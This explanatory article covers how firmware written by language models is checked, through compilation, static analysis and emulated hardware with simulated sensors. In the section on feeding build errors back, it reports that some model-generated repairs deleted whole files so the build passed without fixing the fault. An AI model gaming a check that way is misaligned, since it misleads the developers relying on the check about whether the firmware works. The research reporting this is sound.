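# Checking that embedded code written by language models works: compilation, simulated hardware and the limits of testing

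## Embedded programs and what it means for one to work

Firmware is the program that runs on a microcontroller, the small single-chip computer inside a thermostat, a washing machine or a car door. Language models can now write firmware from a plain description of what a device should do. The model usually works as a coding agent, which can edit files, run the compiler, read the error messages and try again. This works well for ordinary software because the agent can run the program on the same computer and look at the result. Firmware is harder to check because it runs on a different processor and its correctness depends on the hardware connected to that processor, such as a sensor, a motor or a button that someone may press at any time. The code can compile without errors and still misread the sensor, drive the wrong pin or react too late.

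### Inside the chip

A microcontroller combines a processor, memory and input/output circuits. According to a course at Masaryk University, a typical one has a clock speed between 16 and 800 MHz, 16 to 256 KB of working memory, and 32 KB to 2 MB of flash, which stores the program when the power is off. Microcontrollers usually have no file system, screen or general-purpose operating system. Even printing a debugging message can change the program's behaviour.

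The program controls the hardware through registers, which are memory locations connected to circuits. Storing a 1 in a particular bit of one register raises the voltage on a particular pin, one of the chip's metal contacts. Another bit starts a timer. The analog-to-digital converter, which measures a voltage, stores its result in registers for the program to read. On most chips the processor uses the same instructions for registers as for ordinary memory, so the compiler handles all of these operations as ordinary reads and writes to addresses. Code that writes the right number to the neighbouring address by mistake will therefore still compile.

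The effect of a pin's voltage depends on the circuit connected to it. A high pin may turn a lamp on with one wiring and off with another, and a program that assumes the wrong wiring has inverted the pin's polarity.

Chip makers call the on-chip input/output circuits "peripherals". The word also covers components outside the chip that the firmware reads or drives, such as sensors, displays, motors and radios. This second sense matters more for judging whether a device works.

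Firmware can detect events by polling or through interrupts. Polling means checking a pin every so often. Masaryk University's *Interrupts* shows the weakness of this with a loop that computes for up to a second before each check of a button. The program misses any press that starts and ends during that computation. With an interrupt, the hardware makes the processor pause what it is doing, run a short handler function and then resume. FAU's *Interrupts* (2024), a set of university lecture slides, lists typical triggers, including a changed pin, an expired timer and a finished voltage measurement. Interrupts solve the problem of the missed press, but the handler can run between almost any two instructions of the main program. If both access the same variable, the result may depend on exactly when the button is pressed.

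### Buses

Most sensors and displays exchange data with the microcontroller over a bus, which is a few wires plus rules for sending bits along them. Three kinds of bus are common.

A UART connection has one line for each direction and no clock wire, so both sides must agree on a speed, the baud rate, in advance. Mechatronic Systems Group's *Communication Interfaces* gives an example on an STM32F0 microcontroller, where the firmware divides a 48 MHz clock by 115,200 baud and writes the result, about 417, into a register. If the clock actually runs at 8 MHz, the line of code that sets the register still looks correct, but the baud rate is roughly 19,200 and the other side receives garbage.

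SPI adds a clock wire, which the microcontroller drives. It has one data line in each direction and normally a separate select line for every attached device. The two sides still need compatible settings for which clock edge marks a valid bit. SPI has no acknowledgement, so firmware that reads from a disconnected sensor still receives bits.

I2C devices share two wires, one for the clock and one for data. Each device has an address, usually seven bits long. CERN's *The I2C Bus* describes one reading of a temperature sensor. The microcontroller sends the sensor's address, 0x48 in hexadecimal, plus an eighth bit set to "write". The sensor acknowledges by pulling the data line low for one clock cycle. The microcontroller then sends 0x00, the number of the sensor register to be read, and the sensor acknowledges that too. In a second transaction, the microcontroller sends the address again with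 the eighth bit set to "read", and the sensor returns two bytes.

The firmware still has to put those bytes in the right order and convert them to degrees. It can therefore go wrong in at least four places: the address, the register number, the byte order and the conversion formula. If the firmware checks for an acknowledgement, it will usually detect a wrong address, because no device will acknowledge it. The other three mistakes can all produce a number that looks like a temperature.

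### From source code to a running device

A microcontroller is too small to compile its own programs, so a cross-compiler runs on a PC and produces instructions for the microcontroller. The University of Alberta's *Tangible Computing* traces one file through this process. The source file Blink.cpp becomes assembly language, Blink.s, and then object code, Blink.o, which is binary but still contains symbolic names. The linker gives everything a fixed location in memory and writes Blink.elf. A final conversion produces Blink.hex, which can be loaded onto the chip.

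Linking also brings in code written by other people. Arduino's *Sketch build process* describes how the build combines the user's program with standard libraries, which supply functions such as digitalWrite() for setting a pin. Flashing then copies the finished bytes into the chip's program memory, using either a bootloader, which is a small program already on the chip, or a separate hardware device called a programmer. When the chip starts, it runs startup code before the code that the developer or the model wrote.

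Three frameworks appear often in research on generated firmware. Arduino is a beginner-friendly family of boards, tools and libraries. ESP-IDF, the subject of Espressif's *Get Started*, is the manufacturer's development framework for its ESP32 chips, which have built-in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. According to Zephyr Project's *Introduction*, Zephyr is an open source real-time operating system (a compact system that schedules tasks by priority) that supports more than 1,200 boards. Zephyr keeps the hardware description in a separate format, devicetree, so a wrong pin number may be outside the C code.

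### Four requirements

"It works" can mean several things here. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmbedGym*, built a simulated workbench on which coding agents develop firmware, and began from the checks that a human engineer makes before trusting a program on real hardware. They arrange these as four requirements, each stricter than the one before:

1. The program boots and runs on the target microcontroller without crashing.
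2. It sets up its registers correctly and communicates properly with its peripherals, the surrounding circuit and any wireless network.
3. It responds correctly when inputs change, for example when a sensor value moves or somebody presses a button.
4. It does this on time. Zhao and colleagues have sub-millisecond accuracy in mind, for reading inputs and following bus protocols as well as for producing outputs.

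The third requirement is listed separately because many faults don't show while a device is idle. A faulty button handler, for example, can go unnoticed until someone presses the button. Each requirement also takes more to test than the one before. The first needs a real or simulated processor, and the second also needs the peripherals. The third needs someone or something to change the inputs, and the fourth needs a reliable clock.

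### The tank controller

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents five control problems. The easiest involves a tank with one level sensor and one pump. The controller must turn the pump on when the level is below 30, turn it off when the level is above 80, and keep its previous safe output between those values. It must also turn the pump off if a message is malformed or if more than 1000 ms pass without valid data.

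The firmware runs on an emulated ESP32, that is, on software that executes the chip's own instructions on another computer. A simulated tank sends it text messages over UART, such as SENSE LEVEL 25, and the firmware must reply with exact commands such as ACT PUMP ON. A made-up sequence of messages shows the rules in action:

| Time | Message to the controller | Correct pump state | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
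| 0 ms | SENSE LEVEL 25 | on | below 30 |
| 500 ms | SENSE LEVEL 55 | on | in between, so keep the last state |
| 1000 ms | SENSE LEVEL 81 | off | above 80 |
| 1500 ms | SENSE LEVEL 55 | off | in between, so keep the last state |
| 2000 ms | SENSE LEVEL 29 | on | below 30 |
| just after 3000 ms | none since 2000 ms | off | no valid data for over 1000 ms |

The level is 55 at two points, but the correct output is different each time. A program that uses only the current reading cannot get both right, so it must also store its previous action. Engineers call this hysteresis, and it prevents a pump from repeatedly switching on and off when the level hovers around a single threshold.

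Even this small program has to meet all four requirements. It has to start. It has to receive the messages and send back the exact strings, which a wrong baud rate would prevent. It has to respond correctly as the level rises and falls, including in the middle range. It also has to detect at the right time that messages have stopped. If the system timer ticks every 10 ms and the program waits for 1000 ticks, the pump keeps running for ten seconds after the last message.

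The tank tests the last two requirements better than the second, because García-Carrasco and colleagues deliberately replaced the electrical side with text messages. A real tank's controller would more likely measure a voltage or read a sensor over a bus, and switch the pump through a pin and a relay.

The rules are also ambiguous in one case. Suppose the pump is on, a malformed message forces it off, and the next valid level is 55. The previous output was "off", but the last output based on valid data was "on". "Off" is the more cautious reading. Anyone who writes a test for this case has to choose one reading, and the test will then fail every program that follows the other.

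### What a test consists of

A test of firmware has a stimulus, an observation and an oracle. The stimulus is what the test does to the device, such as sending SENSE LEVEL 25. The observation is what the test records afterwards, here the device's reply. The oracle is what determines the correct result, here the rule that the pump must be on when the level is below 30. An assertion requires the observed state at a given time to equal the one determined by the oracle.

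Zhao and colleagues write their tests in this form. One example test sets a temperature sensor to 31 °C at the start and presses a button after one second. At 2 and 2.5 seconds, it asserts that the display reads "31", that the pin of an alarm light is high and that the serial port has printed "31 °C". A program passes only if it compiles, boots and satisfies every assertion.

Any of the three parts can be at fault. A test may never apply the stimulus that would expose a bug, it may read the wrong output, or its oracle may specify the wrong result. Both groups base the final verdict on hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it writes the code, to keep it from tailoring its program to them. These verdicts rest on few observations. The 598 tasks of Zhao and colleagues contain 1,485 stimuli and 2,749 assertions, or about 2.5 stimuli and 4.6 assertions per task, so a program that "works"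 in this sense has given the right output at only a few moments.

The usual score for a model is pass@1, the fraction of tasks it solves with its first answer. If a model writes one program for each of 100 tasks and 80 of the programs pass, its pass@1 is 0.8.

### How many accepted programs are broken

Pass@1 describes the model. Somebody who wants to put a program into a device has a different worry: the program has passed my check, so how likely is it to be broken all the same? The false acceptance share answers this. It is the fraction of accepted programs that are in fact broken, and three numbers determine it:

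- *b*, the fraction of all the programs that are broken
- *m*, the chance that the check misses a broken program and accepts it
- *f*, the chance that the check wrongly rejects a good program

Broken programs that get through make up a fraction *bm* of the total. Good programs make up 1 − *b*, and the check accepts a fraction 1 − *f* of those. Dividing the accepted broken programs by everything accepted gives

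false acceptance share = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

With *b* = 0.2, *m* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.05, 200 of 1,000 programs are broken, and the check accepts 20 of them. It also accepts 760 of the 800 working programs, so about 2.6% of the 780 accepted programs are broken. If a weaker model wrote the programs and half of them were broken, about 9.5% of the programs accepted by the same check would be broken.

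A check that rejects nothing has *m* = 1 and *f* = 0. The formula then becomes *b* / (*b* + 1 − *b*), which equals *b*, so broken programs are as common among the accepted programs as among all the programs checked. The same is true of any check that accepts good and broken programs at equal rates, however many it rejects.

Successful compilation can be almost no evidence that a program works. When Zhao and colleagues gave eight models only compiler feedback, 4,772 of the 4,784 resulting programs compiled. Of those that compiled, 19.9% failed the hardware tests, compared with 20.1% of all 4,784 that either failed to compile or failed the tests.

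The false acceptance share is easy to confuse with *m*. In that experiment *m* was nearly 99%, since almost every broken program compiled, while the share was about 20%. Zhao and colleagues, who call the share the "false discovery rate", confuse the two in their introduction. They write that older checks falsely accept 25–39% of broken firmwares, but by their own definition those figures are the percentage of accepted firmwares that are broken.

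Estimating *b*, *m* and *f* requires a second, better verdict on each program, from more thorough tests or a physical board, and any errors in that verdict carry over into the estimates. The estimates also apply only to the kind of programs used to make them. For example, a check may catch nine out of ten faults in first drafts, but if a model keeps revising its code until the check passes, any remaining faults are ones the check misses, so *m* is 1 for the final programs, whatever it was for the drafts.

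## Compilation as the first check

A generated program must compile before it can run, so most pipelines build it first. Building is also a convenient first check because it usually takes seconds or minutes and needs neither a board nor a test. Rejecting a program that fails to build is nearly always correct, because the program can't run, so *f* is close to zero in the formula for the false acceptance share. The exceptions come from the build set-up, for example when a correct program uses a library that isn't installed.

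Testing a program on real hardware takes far more work than compiling it. In *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested generated firmware on physical boards, which took about 100 hours of human work for 1,890 runs, or roughly three minutes per run. Compiling first saves that time for each program that fails to build.

### What a build rejects

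The compiler starts by reading headers, the files that declare which functions and types a library offers. If it can't find one, the build stops. *PhantomRun* (Fu, Ermedahl and colleagues, 2026), which collected build failures from four open-source embedded projects, gives "fatal error: Arduino.h not found" as a sample message. The compiler also checks the code for grammar errors, such as missing braces, and looks up every name. An undeclared name produces a message like "src/main.c:42:17: error: 'foo' undeclared", which gives the file, line and column. The compiler reports type errors at the same stage, such as treating a plain number as a structure with several fields.

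The linker then needs the body of every function the code calls. "Undefined reference to 'rtems_task_create'", another of the sample messages, means that the code calls this function but none of the linked files contains it. The linker also adds up the memory needed for the program and its fixed variables, and the build fails if the total is too big for the chip. This total leaves out most of the memory that a program allocates while it runs, so a program can link successfully and still run out of memory later.

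Language models tend to make certain build errors. In general C and C++ code, the most common is a missing header, which *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) blames for 35.5% of compilation errors in C and 56.6% in C++. In one of its examples, GPT-4.1-mini used the 32-bit integer type uint32_t without including the header that defines it. Firmware has many similar requirements that are easy to miss. Li and colleagues warn, for example, that recent versions of ESP-IDF report an error if code uses the microsecond delay function without including rom/ets_sys.h. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025), a study of machine-learning code for small devices, lists attempts to call the full TensorFlow library on microcontrollers that can't support it.

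Models also invent functions. The clearest measurement comes from outside firmware. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) attributes 53% of compile failures in unaided first answers to names or overrides that don't exist in the library. Such errors appeared in 41% of the programs by Kimi K2.7 Code, the weakest model, and 17% of those by Claude, the strongest.

A model can also call a real function from the wrong version of a library. *EmbedAgent* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found syntax errors in 211 of 504 ESP-IDF programs (42%) written by four reasoning models from 2025. Common causes included wrong headers and functions incompatible with the ESP-IDF version stated in the prompt.

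### What a build lets through

The compiler checks the program against the rules of the language and the declarations in the headers, so it rejects an invented register name. It accepts the name of a real register even if it is the wrong one, because it has no access to the sensor's datasheet or the wiring.

Zhao and colleagues describe a typical case in which the firmware had to switch an optical sensor between ultraviolet and ambient light every second and report both readings. The agent wrote the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and the ultraviolet reading was always zero. The code built without errors, and the agent, which could check it only with the compiler, submitted it.

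The compiler also accepts the wrong pin polarity, since 0 and 1 are both valid values to write to a pin. It accepts a wrong scaling constant too, because the constant is just a number. The TMP36, a temperature sensor in Li and colleagues' tasks, puts out 0.75 volts at 25 °C. On an Arduino Mega, whose converter divides 5 volts into 1,024 steps, the program reads about 153. If the code assumes a range of 3.3 volts, it converts 153 to 0.49 volts and reports a temperature just below freezing. Code with unit errors also compiles, such as a tank controller that confuses timer ticks with milliseconds.

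Lookup tables can also contain errors that the compiler doesn't catch. One program in Xu and colleagues' tests drove a seven-segment display from a table that gave the digits 0 and 9 the same code, 0x90.

The faults so far involve hardware, but code with plain logic errors can also compile. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that repeatedly read their inputs, run a program and update their outputs. The task was a shift register, a row of four bits in which each bit takes its neighbour's old value and a new bit enters at one end. GPT-4o's program assigned the new bit to the first position, then copied the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth, so each copy read a value that had already been overwritten. Starting from 1111 with a new bit of 0, the row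 became 0000 instead of 0111. Reversing the order of the four assignments fixes the problem, but the compiler accepts both orders.

### Feeding the errors back

Build errors are well suited to automatic repair because the message often includes the exact symbol and line at fault. Fu and colleagues' system, which follows the usual loop, runs the build, extracts the error and the offending code from the log, and sends both to a model with the full source file and an example of how a human fixed a similar error. It then inserts the model's replacement and builds again, for at most five attempts.

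They tested the system on 4,248 build failures reproduced from contributors' proposed changes to the four projects. Most of the failures came from hardware dependencies, and the system repaired up to 45% of them all. The models were small and are now old (about 7 billion parameters, including CodeLlama), so the figure is a poor guide to what current models can do. Some of the generated fixes deleted whole files, which lets a build succeed without correcting the underlying fault. This problem depends less on the models' age, because a loop that checks only whether the build succeeds will count such a fix as a success.

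Even genuine repairs may not produce working firmware. Xu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 one chance to correct its ESP-IDF programs from the compiler's messages. Of the 126 programs, the number with syntax errors fell from 43 to 4, but the number that passed the functional tests rose only from 27 to 35. If every program without a syntax error built, the share of built programs that failed the tests rose slightly, from 67% to 71%. Most of the 39 programs cleared of syntax errors still had other faults.

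On four boards with the Arduino framework, Zhao and colleagues found that agents that could rebuild repeatedly and read the installed headers and library examples had higher pass rates than models given one round of compiler repair. Average pass rates for three models were 77%, 83% and 90% with the single repair, and 81%, 95% and 94% with the agent. Compiler feedback adds little once the code builds. Agents with only this feedback gained just 4.5 percentage points over the 30 steps after the first successful build.

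### How often a program that builds is broken

Li and colleagues provide the cleanest count, because they recorded separately whether each program built and whether it then worked on a physical board. They wrote 42 tasks and ran them on three platforms: an Arduino Mega, an ESP32-S3 with ESP-IDF, and an nRF52840 with Zephyr. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each program in a single pass with no compiler feedback. These are the first attempts, without any added notes on the hardware:

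| Platform | Did not build or flash | Built, but misbehaved | Correct | Broken among those that built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arduino | 3 | 2 | 37 | 2 of 39 (5%) |
| ESP-IDF | 5 | 11 | 26 | 11 of 37 (30%) |
| Zephyr | 3 | 15 | 24 | 15 of 39 (38%) |

The build caught 11 of the 39 programs that failed. On the two platforms other than Arduino, roughly one in three programs that compiled still made the device misbehave, so the Arduino results alone would make compiling look like a better check than it is.

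The results also depended on the difficulty of the task. All 36 programs for the simplest tasks, such as blinking a light or reading a button, built successfully, and only two did not work correctly. Of the 42 programs for the hardest tasks, which combine several components or use interrupts, 37 built successfully, but 17 of those did not work correctly.

Li and colleagues also tried giving the model written notes about the platforms and components. When another language model wrote the notes, without datasheets or error logs, build failures on ESP-IDF fell from 5 to 1, but behaviour failures rose from 11 to 15 and the number of correct programs stayed at 26. Someone who checked only the build would have reported a clear improvement. When human experts wrote the notes, all 126 programs built and 6 misbehaved, but the experts had already seen the model's errors on these same tasks.

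Repeated attempts can also produce code that builds but doesn't work. The paper's discussion mostly quotes the best of five attempts, which makes the results look better than in the table above. Even by that measure, 14 of the 42 tasks on Zephyr without notes never worked, although every task built at least once.

Zhao and colleagues, who include four of the same Duke University researchers, later ran a much larger test on simulated hardware. In the runs with only compiler feedback, agents could build their code as often as their budget allowed but never run it. Of the programs they finally submitted, 99.7% built, but 19.9% of those failed in simulation. That failure rate ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39.0% for the worst. The platforms ranked in the same order as before, with pass rates 9.2 points lower on ESP-IDF and 12.3 points lower on Zephyr than on Arduino.

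The same paper also gives a higher range for compilation as the sole acceptance rule, with 29.0% to 38.7% of accepted programs broken, depending on the microcontroller. This range must come from a different set of programs than the overall rate of 19.9%, which would otherwise lie between the lowest and highest microcontroller rates. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which programs they pooled, but the set behind the higher range must have been weaker.

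Because compilation accepts nearly all code, its false acceptance share mostly reflects how well the code was written. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the compiler did better in one case.

The gap between compiling and working correctly widens as programs get longer. Chen and colleagues tested eight models on writing logic-controller programs without repair. When the reference solution had at most 20 lines, 90.8% of the programs compiled and 87.2% behaved correctly. When it had more than 80 lines, 72.7% compiled and 48.6% behaved correctly. The share of compiled programs that behaved incorrectly rose from 4% to 33%.

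*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Embedded Systems Programming* (2026), in the journal *Future Internet*, covers more models, but with only one task of each type. It gave 27 models eight ESP32 tasks through a chat window. For a program that shows sensor readings on a display and a web page, 19 of the 27 answers compiled at the first attempt. The other eight failed because of display libraries. Across the study, compilation failed most often because the code used a library that didn't exist or called a real one incorrectly. Many answers also relied on abandoned code that is no longer available.

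The results were different for tasks that sent data to a cloud database. With InfluxDB, 11 programs compiled and 6 of them worked. With Firebase, 9 compiled and 8 worked. All the libraries were suitable this time, and the faults were in how the code called them or in the cloud configuration. These counts are too small to give a precise rate, but 6 out of 11 is a poor result for programs that had all compiled.

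Build failures have become much rarer. The 42% of ESP-IDF programs with syntax errors were written by models from early 2025. Five of the 42 ESP-IDF programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one pass failed to build. The agents of late 2026, which had access to a compiler, failed on 12 of 4,784 programs across all platforms. The tasks differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. But as models get better at producing code that compiles, a successful build provides less information about any one program.

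### Warnings and static analysis

A compiler can also warn about code that is legal but suspicious. If a program stores the constant 300 in an unsigned 8-bit variable, which holds at most 255, the GCC compiler warns that the value will change to 44 but still builds the program. Developers can set the compiler to treat warnings as errors, so that any warning stops the build.

Static analysis goes further than compilation by examining possible paths through the code without running it. It looks for faults such as a variable that the program reads before setting it, or a pointer that may be null (pointing to nothing). These faults are dangerous in firmware, and a short test may never trigger them.

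Rejecting every program with a static-analysis finding would discard a good deal of working code, so *f* would no longer be near zero. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models redo 212 small changes to established C projects, then ran the Clang static analyser on the results and on the human originals. The analyser reported 9 to 18 possible null-pointer faults per model, and 23 in the human versions, which the projects had already accepted.

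A low number of findings can also mislead. Qwen3-Coder's code had 53 findings, against 159 for GPT-4o's and 188 for Ministral3's, but 44 of Qwen3-Coder's patches were empty or incomplete, so the analyser had less code to check.

Companies that make cars or medical devices often require a stricter form of this check, based on MISRA C, a set of rules for using C in safety-critical systems. The rules restrict many constructs that compilers accept. Some are mandatory, some are "required" (a developer may break them with a written justification), and some are advisory.

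Öztop (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, asked six AI assistants for code that fully complied with MISRA C. The harder of two tasks was COBS, an encoding that removes all zero bytes from a message so that a zero can mark its end. Each assistant made three attempts. Claude's code broke the fewest MISRA C rules, an average of 1.0 per attempt, but only one of its three programs worked, because the other two added extra zeros. ChatGPT's code broke an average of 5.3 rules per attempt and worked all three times.

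Three attempts are too few to show that following the rules makes code less likely to be correct. The easier task, a checksum, doesn't show this pattern, since Gemini's code had the fewest violations there and worked every time. ChatGPT had also written an unrequested decoder, so it had more code that could break rules. The COBS result does show that code can satisfy almost every rule and still produce the wrong output, because none of the rules describes what the output should be.

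The totals also mix serious faults with matters of style. About half of the 132 violations on the COBS task were of a single advisory rule, that a function should have only one exit point. Only three concerned pointer arithmetic that could produce an invalid address and so corrupt memory.

Developers can feed these findings back to a model, as they would compiler errors. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test with the C++ version of the rules, in which each model corrected a violation once told about it in the prompt. Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) automated this in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* for 5,000 general C tasks, with up to three rounds of repair. For CodeLlama 7B, a small, older model, the share of programs with security findings fell from 49% to 19%, and the share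 that didn't compile fell from 46% to 28%.

Their system scores the versions of each program and picks the best one. A program that doesn't compile gets 0, and one that compiles with no findings from either analysis tool gets the maximum of 1.0. The score doesn't depend on whether the program does its job, so a sorting program that leaves its list unsorted can still get 1.0.

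## Running the compiled program on simulated hardware

A developer has to run a program to see whether it does its job. An emulator can execute the chip's machine instructions on another computer, so the developer doesn't need a physical board. Peripheral models imitate the sensors, buttons and displays around the chip, supplying the program's inputs and receiving its outputs.

### Inside an emulator

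The open-source emulator avr8js imitates AVR chips, the 8-bit microcontrollers on the classic Arduino boards. Wokwi's 2019 blog post *AVR8js* describes how it works. The emulator keeps the chip's state in ordinary variables: the program, the contents of memory, the position of the next instruction and a count of elapsed clock cycles. A loop repeatedly calls one very long function, which decodes the next instruction and updates those variables as the chip would.

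The example program in the post blinks a lamp on pin 13, which this chip controls through the sixth bit of the register at address 0x25. The emulator attaches a function, called a hook, to that address and runs it on every write. The hook compares the old value with the new one and prints "ON" or "OFF" if the sixth bit has changed. The firmware needs no changes because it only has to store a number at an address, as it would on the chip.

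Renode, an emulator that can simulate whole boards, uses the same principle. According to Renode's *Peripheral modeling guide*, the processor's part of the emulator handles accesses to ordinary memory, and all others go to a simulated system bus, which passes each one to the model at its address. If there is no model there, Renode logs a warning and either ignores the write or returns 0 for the read. The program keeps running, so the warning may be the only sign that it wrote to a nonsensical address.

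Some hardware registers behave differently from memory. Some reset to zero when read, and others clear a bit when the program writes a 1 to it. If the simulator stored that 1 as memory would, the bit would stay set, and correct firmware might wait forever for it to clear.

### One temperature reading

Two tests written for Renode show what happens when firmware reads an I2C sensor. The first, in Ac6's *EFR32 I2CControllerTests*, operates the I2C controller of an EFR32 microcontroller one register at a time. The second, in the code of the Open Se Cura project, sets a simulated TMP103 temperature sensor to 29 °C, starts the firmware and waits for a line of text on the serial port. If the EFR32 were reading that TMP103, at bus address 0x70, the steps would be these:

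1. The firmware stores a 1 in the controller's command register to start a transfer. The emulator recognises the address and calls the model of the I2C controller instead of changing memory.
2. The firmware stores 0xE0 in the transmit register. This is 0x70 shifted left by one bit, with a final 0 for "write". The controller model reports an acknowledgement only if a sensor model is attached at 0x70.
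3. The firmware stores 0x00, the number of the sensor's temperature register. The controller model passes this byte to the sensor model, which records that register 0 is now selected.
4. The firmware starts a second transfer with 0xE1, the same address with a final 1 for "read".
5. The sensor model converts 29 °C into the byte that the real sensor would send. The TMP103 reports whole degrees in a single byte, so the result is 0x1D.
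6. The controller model puts 0x1D in its receive register. The firmware reads that register, converts the byte and prints the temperature.

The sensor model is a state machine, so its output depends on earlier commands as well as the current one. If a sensor starts in sleep mode, for example, a good model returns no new measurements until the firmware wakes it. The models by Zhao and colleagues include the component's internal registers, command sequence and conversion formulas.

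The person running a simulated test sets the temperature, so they know what the firmware should print. If they set the sensor to 29 °C and the firmware prints 32, something is wrong. A real sensor on a desk might read 24 °C when the room is at 21 °C, and nobody would suspect the conversion formula.

Renode's *Sensors and virtual environment* describes two ways to set such values. A user can give one sensor its own temperature, or connect several sensors to a shared environment so that they all measure the same temperature. The shared environment is useful for firmware that compares two sensors and raises an alarm when they disagree.

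Simulated devices can also be more or less detailed. Intel's *Modeling I2C Devices*, a guide to the company's Simics simulator, describes two options, which are transferring whole bytes and modelling the individual signal lines. Simulating whole-byte transfers is easier and is enough to catch a wrong register number, but it can't reveal electrical faults, such as the absence of the pull-up resistors that a real I2C bus needs.

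### Voltages and network partners

A knob or a light-dependent resistor changes a voltage instead of sending bytes, and how the voltage changes depends on the wiring. Zhao and colleagues therefore connect the chip's pins to ngspice, a program that calculates the voltages in a circuit. Such programs rely on the rule that the total current flowing into any junction equals the total current flowing out.

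Take a resistor *R*₁ between a supply voltage *V*ₛ and an input pin, and a light-dependent resistor *R*₂ between the pin and ground. The pin itself draws almost no current, so the same current flows through both resistors:

(*V*ₛ − *V*) / *R*₁ = *V* / *R*₂, which gives *V* = *V*ₛ · *R*₂ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂)

With a 5-volt supply and 10 kΩ for *R*₁, a light-dependent resistor of 2.5 kΩ in bright light puts 1 volt on the pin. In the dark its resistance may rise to 40 kΩ, which puts 4 volts on the pin. Firmware that expects a higher voltage to mean more light will switch a night lamp on at noon. Swapping the two resistors makes the same firmware correct. To distinguish these cases, a simulator must model the circuit and not just the light-dependent resistor.

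The solver recalculates the voltages whenever a pin, knob or button changes. It can expose inverted logic like this, as well as wrong scaling and floating inputs (pins connected to nothing).

Firmware that uses a radio also needs another device or a server to communicate with. For Wi-Fi, Zhao and colleagues connect the emulated chip's network interface to a container, an isolated software environment on the host computer. The container runs a web server, a database, a time server and a broker for MQTT, a common messaging protocol for small devices. For Bluetooth, they simulate a smartphone, using a second emulated microcontroller as its radio and Python code for the rest of its Bluetooth software.

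These partners can be simpler than real ones. MicroPythonOS's *Emulating ESP32 on desktop* describes an emulated ESP32 that finds a fixed list of Wi-Fi networks and can't use encryption, so the user has to leave the password blank. Firmware that handles passwords wrongly could still connect there. Renode can also route simulated Ethernet, serial and CAN messages (CAN is a bus common in cars) to programs on the PC or to physical devices, according to *STM32H7 Renode Reference Platform* (2026) by Antmicro, the company that develops Renode.

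### Four tools compared

The emulators differ mostly in the simulated hardware they include. Wokwi describes avr8js as the core of its simulator but not all of it. Someone who uses avr8js alone must supply the compiled program and write the simulation of any external component.

QEMU is a general-purpose emulator for many processor families, but its support for microcontrollers varies a great deal. QEMU's *AVR System emulator* lists only a serial port and a 16-bit timer for the Arduino boards, which is enough to run a small operating system but not to measure a voltage. Espressif maintains its own version of QEMU for the ESP32. Espressif's *QEMU Emulator* states that this version emulates the processor, the memory and "several peripherals", meaning circuits on the chip.

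Wokwi is a simulator that runs in the web browser. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the user chooses a board and parts, and a structured text file records which pins are connected to each other. Wokwi also publishes an emulator for the Raspberry Pi Pico and a command-line tool for automated tests.

| Tool | What it executes | Hardware that comes with it | What the user adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| avr8js | compiled code for 8-bit AVR chips | timers and pins of the chip | all external components |
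| QEMU | compiled code for many processors | depends on the chip, from two devices on AVR to several on the ESP32 | most external components |
| Renode | compiled code for one or more boards | on-chip circuits, some sensors, links between boards | models of missing components |
| Wokwi | compiled code for Arduino, ESP32 and Pico boards | LEDs, buttons, displays, sensors and their wiring | the circuit, from available parts |

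Zhao and colleagues use avr8js for two AVR chips, a modified QEMU for the ESP32-S3 and Renode for the nRF52840. Renode has its own sensor models, although Zhao and colleagues write that each emulator models only the processor chip. Renode's sensor models are written in C# and won't run in the other two emulators. Modelling 41 components separately for three emulators would take 123 models.

The emulators share an interface. Each one translates pin changes, timer events and bus transfers into the same set of events, and a single Python model of each component responds to them. The 41 models take up 11,600 of the system's 32,300 lines of code, and the tests that compare them with the datasheets take up another 6,800.

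### Where to draw the boundary

Every simulation runs some real code and replaces the rest. Zhao and colleagues put the boundary between the two at the chip's pins and radio, so the emulator runs the same compiled file that a developer would flash onto a board, including the libraries and the operating system.

Running the compiled program on simulated hardware catches faults that depend on the processor. On an AVR chip, C's standard integer type, `int`, has 16 bits and holds at most 32,767. A program that multiplies 200 by 200 in this type typically gets −25,536 on the chip, but 40,000 on a PC.

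In the tank task of García-Carrasco and colleagues, the boundary is the serial port, which carries the text messages described earlier. QEMU runs the real firmware and exposes the emulated UART as a local network connection. A Python program at the other end simulates the tank.

That program is a plant model, a simulation of the physical process that the firmware controls. The tank's state consists of the level, the pump's setting and the simulated time. At each step, the program adds the inflow to the level if the pump is on and subtracts the outflow. If the pump adds 3 units per step and the drain removes 1, the level rises by 2 per step while the pump is on. If the firmware turns the pump on at level 29, the level reaches 81 after 26 steps. The firmware then has to turn the pump off, or the level will keep rising.

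The firmware's output affects its next input in the simulation, which doesn't happen when a test script supplies readings at fixed times. This matters in the second of the five control tasks, which involves a heated chamber. The controller must heat below 47 °C and stop above 52 °C, but the chamber responds slowly, and its temperature must never exceed 56 °C. A controller can apply both thresholds correctly and still overheat the chamber, because the temperature can keep rising after the heater switches off. To prevent this, the controller has to switch the heater off between 50 and 52 °C if the temperature is rising. A fixed list of readings could be used to check that the heater switches off at the right reading, but not how the chamber's temperature changes afterwards.

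Because text replaces the electrical side, the approach says little about a program that mainly has to operate an unfamiliar sensor.

A third approach, used in *LEMIX* (Tanksalkar, Muralee and colleagues, 2025), does without the microcontroller by turning the source code of embedded applications into ordinary Linux programs for a PC. Most real-time operating systems have a version that runs on Linux, with Linux threads in place of tasks and signals in place of interrupts. LEMIX links the application with that version and removes most of the chip-specific assembly code. It also finds the fixed addresses the program uses to access registers. Reads from these addresses then take their values from the program's standard input, writes to them have no effect, and interrupts arrive at random times.

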